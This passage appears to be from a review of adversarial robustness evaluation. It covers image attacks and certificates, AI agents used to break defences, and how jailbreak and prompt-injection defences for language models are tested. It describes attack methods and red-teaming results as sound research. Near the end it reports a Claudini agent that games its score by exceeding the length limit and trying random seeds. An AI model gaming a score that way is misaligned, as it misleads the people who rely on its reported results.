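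Yu and colleagues' attack lowers the scores of the correct class and its dummy together, because lowering only the higher one could leave the other as the top score. It adjusts the weight on each score as it runs. It also rescales the logits, for much the same reason as the DLR loss does.

They also tested a dummy-class defence built on PGD training. Its accuracy was 71.72% under a Carlini-Wagner attack, 60.64% under PGD and 56.80% under AutoAttack. Their own attack reduced this to 35.60% after 100 steps, and to 26.42% in a longer version that also targeted particular classes. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network has an accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The architectures may differ, but adding dummy classes seems to have made adversarial training less effective while raising its score on the standard test.

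## How close attacks come to the true minimum, and how a failed attack is spotted

The attack built for dummy-class networks lowered accuracy much further than AutoAttack did, and a better attack might lower it further still. Running more attacks can't show how far a result is from the true value. That requires working out the true value another way or testing the attack itself.

### Carlini-Wagner against a proven minimum

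In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the changes found by the Carlini-Wagner attack with the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. They used Reluplex, a program that takes a network, an image and a distance, and either proves no adversarial example lies within that distance or returns one. Suppose the attack finds an example at 0.040. Reluplex then checks 0.020. If it proves there is no example that close, the minimum is between 0.020 and 0.040, and it checks 0.030 next. The search stops when the remaining range is narrower than 0.001.

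Computing time grows so fast with network size that Reluplex could handle only a few hundred units. Carlini, Katz and colleagues therefore trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units, which still got 97% of digits right. They trained a second copy with PGD adversarial training. For each of ten digits, they targeted all nine wrong classes, which gave 90 cases per network and norm. The table covers only the cases in which Reluplex finished.

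| Network and norm | Cases finished | Carlini-Wagner, average | True minimum, average | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The gaps don't match the two averages beside them, presumably because each is an average of the gaps in individual cases. Excluding the second row, where too few cases finished, the attack came within 12% of the minimum on average. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled on a worse adversarial example. A small push towards the true minimum corrected this, but random pushes did not help much, so restarting from random points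 is only a partial remedy.

These are good results for the attack, but they come from a tiny network with ordinary gradients, so they don't show how well it works against defences that mask gradients. The researchers also left out L2, the norm used in the main Carlini-Wagner attack. The cases that ran out of time may have differed from the rest.

The same method can test a defence. In the 35 L-infinity cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a 4.2-fold increase that no future attack can overturn. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the adversarially trained network was easier to fool, by 12.8% on average.

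### Successors to DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

Croce and Hein note that the exact minimum is impractical to compute for networks of normal size. Researchers have therefore concentrated on better attacks. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced DDN, an attack that avoids the Carlini-Wagner attack's slow search for the constant c. DDN sets the length of the change directly and uses the gradient only for the direction. If the altered image fools the network, DDN makes the next change slightly shorter. Otherwise, it makes the next change slightly longer. With adjustments of 5%, a change of length 0.50 becomes 0.475 after a success and 0.525 after a failure. The paper reports results comparable with the best L2 attacks in far fewer steps.

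The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. As *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it, FMN starts from the unaltered image with no limit on the change. It then alternates between moving the image towards misclassification within the current limit and lowering the limit while the image fools the network. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) reports that FMN found smaller changes in less time than earlier attacks in L0, L1 and L-infinity, and did about as well as the best of them in L2.

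Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues repaired DeepFool instead. The shortest change meets the decision boundary at a right angle, and DeepFool's often does not. SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the label changes, then keeps only the part of the total change r that is parallel to the gradient g at that point:

r ← (r · g / ‖g‖²) g

If r is (0.3, 0.4) and g is (0, 2), the new change is (0, 0.4), and the length falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the shorter change no longer fools the network, DeepFool runs again from there.

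On a CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the median L2 change from 0.15 to 0.10 and raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. Applying the correction three times after every DeepFool step reduced the median only to 0.14. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that repeated corrections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

### AttackBench and equal budgets

Each of these papers used its own networks, settings and running times. With AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations under the same conditions. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, forward and backward combined. A wrapper around the network counted the passes and recorded the smallest successful change, even if the attack itself returned a worse one.

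To score an attack, they plot accuracy against budget and measure the area A under the curve. They do the same for an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest change that any implementation found for each image, and call its area A*. If ρ is the ordinary accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the best attack's curve reaches zero, then

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Both areas stop at ε₀. Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Then ε₀ is 0.8 and A* is 0.5. If an attack finds changes of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the 0.9 counts as 0.8, so A is 0.55. The attack scores (0.8 − 0.55)/(0.8 − 0.5), or 83%.

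The table gives L2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks. For each attack, it shows the best implementation among those that fooled the network on at least 90% of images.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| Certified defence | 57.6% | 58.3% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 27.1% | 95.2% | 98.0% | 93.9% |
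| k-Winners-Take-All | 1.2% | 79.0% | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 50.0% | 95.5% | 96.6% | 96.4% |

On three of the networks, Carlini-Wagner is still close to its successors, even though it was at a disadvantage. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten its search to fit the limit, from the default of about 10,000 steps in most implementations. DeepFool's results are much worse, and it used only about 160 of the 2,000 passes allowed on the undefended network. On k-Winners-Take-All, one implementation fooled the network on every image, but with changes so large that it scored 0.9%.

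An attack's score can depend more on which library the code comes from than on which attack it is. On the undefended network, Carlini-Wagner scored 96.0% in the AdvLib library and 65.3% in Torchattacks, another library, where it stopped after about 400 passes. Both versions fooled the network on every image. Averaged over the five networks, FMN scored 90.8% in AdvLib and 54% in Foolbox.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a short follow-up, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) emphasise Auto-PGD in L1, which scored 90.9% in one version and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). They credit the higher score to AdvLib, but the detailed results suggest that it came from the inventors' own code. The ART version starts from five random points instead of one and uses up its passes before trying small budgets. Cinà and colleagues list three causes of unreliable comparisons between attacks: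 different networks and measures, rewritten code that nobody has checked against the original, and unequal running times.

One very robust image can inflate the optimality score. If the example above had a fifth image on which every attack succeeded at a distance of 10, the 83% would become 99%. Published scores for implementations that often fail are also probably too high. On the undefended network, for example, the Torchattacks version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward pass. Its success rate was only 5.2%, about the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack. By the formula it should score zero, but its published score is 66.2%.

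No single attack averaged 100% optimality, so combining several should give a better estimate. Scionis and colleagues wrote a program to choose the combination. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack most increases average optimality per added pass. They tested the resulting combinations on 13 defences that the program had not used. In L2, a combination limited to 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. In L-infinity, the new combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10.

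Scionis and colleagues also checked how much a ranking depends on the chosen budget. When they used budgets other than RobustBench's standard ones, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in L2, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two in L-infinity. They propose ranking defences by the whole curve instead.

All these scores compare attacks with one another, not with the true minimum. If a defence stops every attack in the collection, the best attack still scores 100%.

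### Six indicators of a failed attack

An attack that has gone wrong usually leaves signs of this in its calculations. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduces automatic checks for six of these signs.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program returns an error | Replace the faulty step with a smooth stand-in (BPDA) |
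| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | Average over many random points |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later, failed image | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The lowest loss was still falling noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
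| Transfer failure | The image fools the model that the tester attacked but not the real defence | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

For incomplete optimisation, "noticeably" means by at least 1% of the total fall in the loss. If the loss falls from 5.0 to 1.0 over 100 steps and is 1.2 after step 90, the last ten steps account for 0.2 of the total fall of 4.0, or 5%, so the indicator triggers.

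The tester applies the checks in a fixed order:

1. Check ten images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, and fix any problem before running the attack.
2. Run the attack on all the images.
3. Check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, apply the remedies and repeat the attack on the affected images.
4. If the attack still fails and nothing has triggered, run it without a limit on ten images.

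Pintor and colleagues found silent success, an ordinary programming fault, in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

They tried the indicators on seven defences with flawed evaluations, and each evaluation triggered at least one indicator. The table shows accuracy on 100 images before and after the remedies.

| Defence | Indicators triggered | Original attack | Repaired attack |
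|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
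| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

No indicator triggered when PGD was working properly, on either an undefended network or an adversarially trained one. Two such controls are too few to show how often the indicators give false alarms. The remedies were not always enough. On k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators were still active at 9% accuracy, and correctly so, since Tramèr and colleagues had already brought accuracy close to zero.

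Pintor and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD on six more models from the literature, five of them listed on RobustBench. The unconstrained attack failed on some images for all six, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. This seems right for one model, where the attack failed on all ten images and the measured accuracy of 90% is far above the 73.71% of the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench in 2026. The other five results are harder to interpret, because failures on two to five of the ten images show that the unconstrained attack can get stuck, but not that it missed adversarial examples within 8 levels.

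### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators recognise only failures that someone has already described. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test that doesn't depend on knowing why an attack fails. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

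1. Remove the network's last layer and keep everything else, including whatever protects it.
2. Make many randomly altered copies of the image. Some lie well inside the budget ε, and one or more lie exactly at distance ε.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the inner copies in one class and the copies at distance ε in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
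4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits are about as large as the original network's.
5. Run the designer's attack on the new two-class network, starting from the original image.

Each copy at distance ε is now an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that finds no adversarial example is too weak for this network, so its failure on the real defence is not evidence that the defence is robust. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95.

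The test can be too easy, so its designers also try random changes, about as many as the attack makes queries. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, passing is not evidence that the attack works. The tester starts with a hard version, for example one with many inner copies and few planted examples, and makes it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack doesn't reach that rate on any version, it fails the test.

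Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted examples are images that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version if the detector rejects very few images. In the second, the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Two of those 11 covered defences that nobody had yet broken. One of the two scored 0.04, and the code let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. Correcting this and running PGD for 75 steps instead of 20 cut the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other evaluation had ignored a detector, and attacking the classifier and detector together cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

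Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack code worked, but the designers had set it to move images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes changed a wrong prediction to the correct one. The test can't catch this error, because the altered network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time and nobody could make the test harder.

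All 13 evaluations were flawed, so the experiment shows how often the test detects a flawed evaluation but can't show how often it wrongly flags a sound one. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95, even though they broke the defences. A low score therefore means that a stronger attack probably exists, though the attack tested may still break the defence.

### What a certificate adds

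A pass on either test still leaves open the possibility of a better attack. Only a proof rules that out, and most proof methods, like Reluplex, work only on small networks. Randomised smoothing, which takes the network's most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, avoids this limit because it never analyses the inside of the network. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no L2 change shorter than

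R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.788, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.8 and R is 0.4. The formula works because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud still covers the same points.

Suppose this image has a certificate of 0.4, and an attack on the same smoothed classifier finds an adversarial example at 0.9. As *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes, any successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest adversarial change, so the true minimum lies between 0.4 and 0.9. These results prove the claim that the classifier withstands every change of up to 0.3 and refute the same claim for 1.0. The claim for 0.6 remains undecided, but an attack that succeeds at 0.55 would refute it and a certificate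 of 0.65 would prove it.

The same applies to a whole test set. Suppose that at a budget of 0.6, certificates cover 50 of 100 correctly classified images and attacks fool 30. Robust accuracy is then between 50% and 70%. A paper would report 70% if it used only the attacks and 50% if it used only the certificates.

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for L2 changes of up to 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. But a change of 0.5 is very small when spread evenly over a photograph's roughly 150,000 pixel values. It moves each value by a third of one brightness level, while RobustBench's ImageNet attacks may move every value by four levels. Also in 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues judged that certified defences were still less robust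 than adversarial training.

Certification can also greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered images. The certified CIFAR-10 network in AttackBench seems to misclassify about 61% of them, since the version of Auto-PGD that made a single forward pass was counted as fooling it that often.

A certificate from randomised smoothing applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the same network run once without noise. The program can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester sets in advance. The certificate covers one image and one norm, and doesn't cover a rotation or a sticker that changes the image by more than R. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct, so a cat misclassified as a dog can be certified to remain a dog under every change shorter than 0.4.

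## AI agents as testers, and robustness claims for language models, 2023 to 2026

Few models in use have a robustness certificate, so most claims of robustness still depend on somebody having tried to break the defence. Carlini (2023) says in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* that an experienced attacker can usually do this in a few hours without new ideas. But hundreds of new defences appear every year, and breaking 300 at five hours each would take 1,500 hours, most of an expert's working year. The expert would also get little credit, because academics do not usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *AutoAdvExBench*). Published re-tests therefore tend to cover about ten defences at a time, and most defences never get one.

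### GPT-4 as a research assistant

In 2023 Carlini gave part of this work to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The target was AI-Guardian, an image defence published at a leading security conference that year. The defender keeps three things secret: a mask that hides some of the pixels, a pattern that fills them in, and a reshuffled list of class labels. The network learns to label ordinary images correctly and to give the reshuffled label when the pattern is present. To classify an image, the defender inserts the pattern, runs the network and reverses the reshuffling. Attackers have the network's weights and can query the defended version, but they don't know the secrets.

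Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because its results looked impossible. Attacks reportedly succeeded at most 30% of the time, even when they could change each pixel by 2.0, twice the distance from black to white. A low success rate when attacks can make such large changes is a known warning sign of a faulty evaluation.

Carlini described each step of the attack in words, and GPT-4 wrote all the code. To find the mask, for example, the program starts from a black image, brightens one pixel at a time and checks whether the defended model's logits change. If they don't, the mask hides that pixel. This takes 785 queries for an MNIST image. The attack recovered all three secrets on each of 100 test models. On the designers' own model it produced the chosen wrong label 92% of the time, and Carlini reports that robustness fell from 98% to 8%.

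GPT-4 rarely made mistakes in routine code, but it made more in complicated algorithms. It never asked what an unclear instruction meant, and it implemented Carlini's bad ideas as readily as his good ones. Carlini had no doubt that writing the code by hand would have been faster.

### An agent without an expert

AutoAdvExBench tests whether an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and react to the results, can break image defences on its own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched for defences in about 612,000 preprints from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to just over 10,000, and OpenAI's GPT-4o cut them to 1,652. The researchers then chose 211 papers by hand that proposed clearly different defences and had public code. Most of that code did not run even after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions. This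 left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The researchers added 24 exercise-style cases from a self-study course on evaluating robustness, whose creators had rewritten published defences to make them as easy as possible to analyse.

The agent receives the code of a defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return an altered version of each image. The budget is 8 levels per pixel for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. A program then runs the defended model on the altered images and counts the errors, so nobody has to judge whether the attack worked.

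Under a rough rule, a defence counts as broken if an attack reduces its accuracy to less than half of its ordinary accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with 87.3% ordinary and 44.04% robust accuracy, would only just count as unbroken. A defence with a claimed robust accuracy of 80% would also count as unbroken if an attack reduced it to 50%, although the attack would have refuted the claim. Carlini and colleagues also warn against treating a success on the benchmark as a definitive break, because some of the implementations are simplified or may have poor settings.

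General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that works through four steps, much as a human attacker would. The table shows the number of real-code defences, out of 51, on which the agent reached each step with different models.

| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
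| Compute useful gradients through it | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Make the fast gradient sign method work | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Extend it to PGD and break the defence | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The agent failed on 40 defences with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of these models on real code. Half of those failures came at the first step, before any attack began. Many defences alter the image in ordinary Python code, which the agent could not convert into operations that support gradients. The models broke none of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming framework, because they kept calling functions that this version does not have.

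The remaining failures had more to do with the real difficulty of the task. When a defence contained a step with no derivative, the agent seldom found a good substitute for it. In one case it wrote a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. When PGD failed because the gradients pointed in useless directions, the agent never found a way around the problem.

In July 2025 Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published a version with newer models. The second row below comes from the March version.

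| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real-code defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, which use tidy code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defences as 3.5 Sonnet on real code.

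In the March version, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, so all 75 would cost less than $300, far less than an expert's time. But the agent fails on nearly two-thirds of real defences, so its failure to break one is weak evidence that the defence is robust. Some of its successes may also have depended partly on memory, since other researchers had already published attacks on several of the defences. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because giving the agent the earlier attack paper did not help it significantly.

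These figures are for models from the first half of 2025 and are a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026. Many of the models' failures came from old libraries and tangled code, so an agent that programs better would break more of these defences even if it knew no more about adversarial examples.

### No norm and no budget

Many of the same researchers now study defences for language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that robustness to these attacks is harder to define, achieve and measure than robustness to small changes in an image.

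In image classification, a small Lp distance roughly guarantees that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the correct label stays the same. Attacks on language models have no original input to stay close to, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the attacker typed. Researchers therefore almost always set no distance limit for these attacks. Without one, they cannot plot accuracy against the attack budget, and they lose the warning signs that revealed problems with AI-Guardian.

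Some attacks should not count, even without a limit. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful text produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a common limit based on how improbable the attacker's text is. An N-gram model estimates the probability of each word from the few words before it, and the perplexity of a text with n words is

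perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | the preceding words) )

If every word has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A perplexity limit rules out the gibberish that automatic searches often produce, but it is probably much less effective against a fluent message written by a person. The proposal also counts the computation each attack uses, so that attacks can be compared on equal terms.

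Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that losing a well-defined threat model is an acceptable consequence of finally studying real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues had criticised image researchers for studying an attacker that nobody could find in practice. Researchers could still define a toy problem for language models, for instance by allowing only short additions to a prompt. Rando and colleagues want both kinds of work, as long as each paper makes clear whether it aims to fix a real weakness or to advance the science.

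### Who decides whether an attack worked

A wrong label is easy to count. For a prompt injection, the tester can often check directly whether the model took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. Scoring a jailbreak requires judging whether the answer is harmful, and most researchers use another model for this, either a classifier trained for the task or a chat model with grading instructions.

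*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares such judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A judge's precision is the share of the answers it flags that really are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three chat models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The success rate that a paper reports is then

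reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

If half of the answers were harmful and the judges performed as measured, the classifier would give a success rate of 58%, the best chat model between 35% and 40%, and the worst chat model between 3% and 4%. A defence could appear to stop nearly every attack because the judge missed the successful ones. The judges were also easy to mislead deliberately.

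Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. Rando and colleagues also warn that a defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the two models make the same mistakes.

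### Fixed prompts in place of fixed attacks

Automatic search also works less well on text. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, so the gradient gives the attack a useful direction. Text changes by whole words or word pieces, and replacing one can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. One standard method queries the model 256,000 times to optimise a string of 20 word pieces, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). For images, algorithms such as PGD need little compute and beat anything a person could do by hand. Against language models, expert human attackers still routinely did better than the algorithms in 2025, as they do in most of computer security.

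Because strong attacks were slow and costly, many designers tested their defences on a published collection of prompts that had worked against some earlier model. Nasr and colleagues argue that this is a worse form of the mistake made with fixed attack suites. An attack suite computes new adversarial examples for each classifier, whereas a prompt collection stays the same. A defence can score well by recognising those prompts, especially if its designers trained it on similar ones. Other designers ran a general search method with little computation and did not adapt it to their defence.

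Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences and got past all of them, with attack success rates above 90% for most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They checked every success by hand, so unreliable judges do not explain the difference. The defences cannot be ranked by these rates, because the tests differed between them.

They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, at least one participant succeeded in every case, while an automatic search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the participants because it sets the combined results of many people against a single method, but it still shows that the search missed some weaknesses.

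A small group of researchers has largely made the case for applying the image standard to language models. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote the 2020 re-test of thirteen image defences, *AutoAdvExBench*, *Position* and *The Attacker Moves Second*. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *AutoDojo*. They tested ten defences against prompt injection and found that fixed benchmarks often greatly overstate protection. But some defences held up, especially those that restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

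### AI-run attack research as a minimum

*Claudini* (2026) proposes that every new defence should have to withstand attack research run by AI agents. The agents receive a library of more than 30 published attack methods, a program that scores new ones and a fixed amount of computation. They write a new method, test it, study the result and try again, for 100 rounds or more. Their best methods outperformed all the earlier ones against two language models trained for safety or security tasks.

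Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known ideas. Agents that started with only one earlier method did much worse. This fits the proposal reasonably well, since Tramèr and colleagues needed only known techniques to break thirteen image defences.

One agent began to game the score once it ran out of real improvements, for example by exceeding the length limit and trying many random seeds. Its scores improved on the training cases but not on new ones. An agent that tests defences could report false breaks in the same way, so someone has to check its successes. This is simple for an image but harder when a judge has to decide whether the attack succeeded.

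The evidence does not fully support the proposal. *Claudini*'s agents improved general attack methods, some of them on unrelated models, whereas an adaptive attack starts from the details of one defence. AutoAdvExBench tests more directly whether agents can build adaptive attacks. *Claudini*'s methods also need the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model.

AutoDojo is a less demanding alternative for testing agents that read untrusted material. Its attacker is told only whether each attempt succeeded, and uses a language model to revise the attack. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on one model, let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks. Nasr and colleagues had succeeded 71% of the time against the same filter with an attack that also used the filter's confidence scores. The two tests used different setups, but the gap is a reason to treat AutoDojo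 as a minimum test, not a measure of robustness.

### What adaptive tests cost and fixed ones still offer

Ma and colleagues object that attacks involving a person are neither reproducible nor practical on a large scale. Automatic attacks are not fully reproducible either. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran the same attack several times on an unprotected language model and compared which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. The correlation between two runs was 0.62, where 1 would mean identical results. At the attack's success rate of about 74%, this implies that roughly 15 of the 100 requests succeed in one run and fail in the other. Results also depended on the choice of attack. With a guard classifier in place, one attack succeeded on 3% of requests and another on 19% with a thirtieth of the search effort.

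The strength of an adaptive benchmark also varies with the model. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, reports that AutoDojo raised attack success only slightly in tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and omits those results for that reason.

An attacker's success rate can rise with repeated attempts even if it learns nothing from them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark with 21 scenarios, AI attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on their first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed 14% of the time. Three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one alone, so a tester who uses only one can miss more than half of them.

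Repeating all this for every update of a model would be expensive, and the results would vary from run to run. A fixed set of prompts is cheap to run and identical each time, which makes it useful for comparing versions, provided that the judge also stays the same. If a new version fails on prompts that the old one withstood, the developer has found a real weakness. Withstanding more prompts is weaker evidence of robustness, because the new version's training data may have included them.
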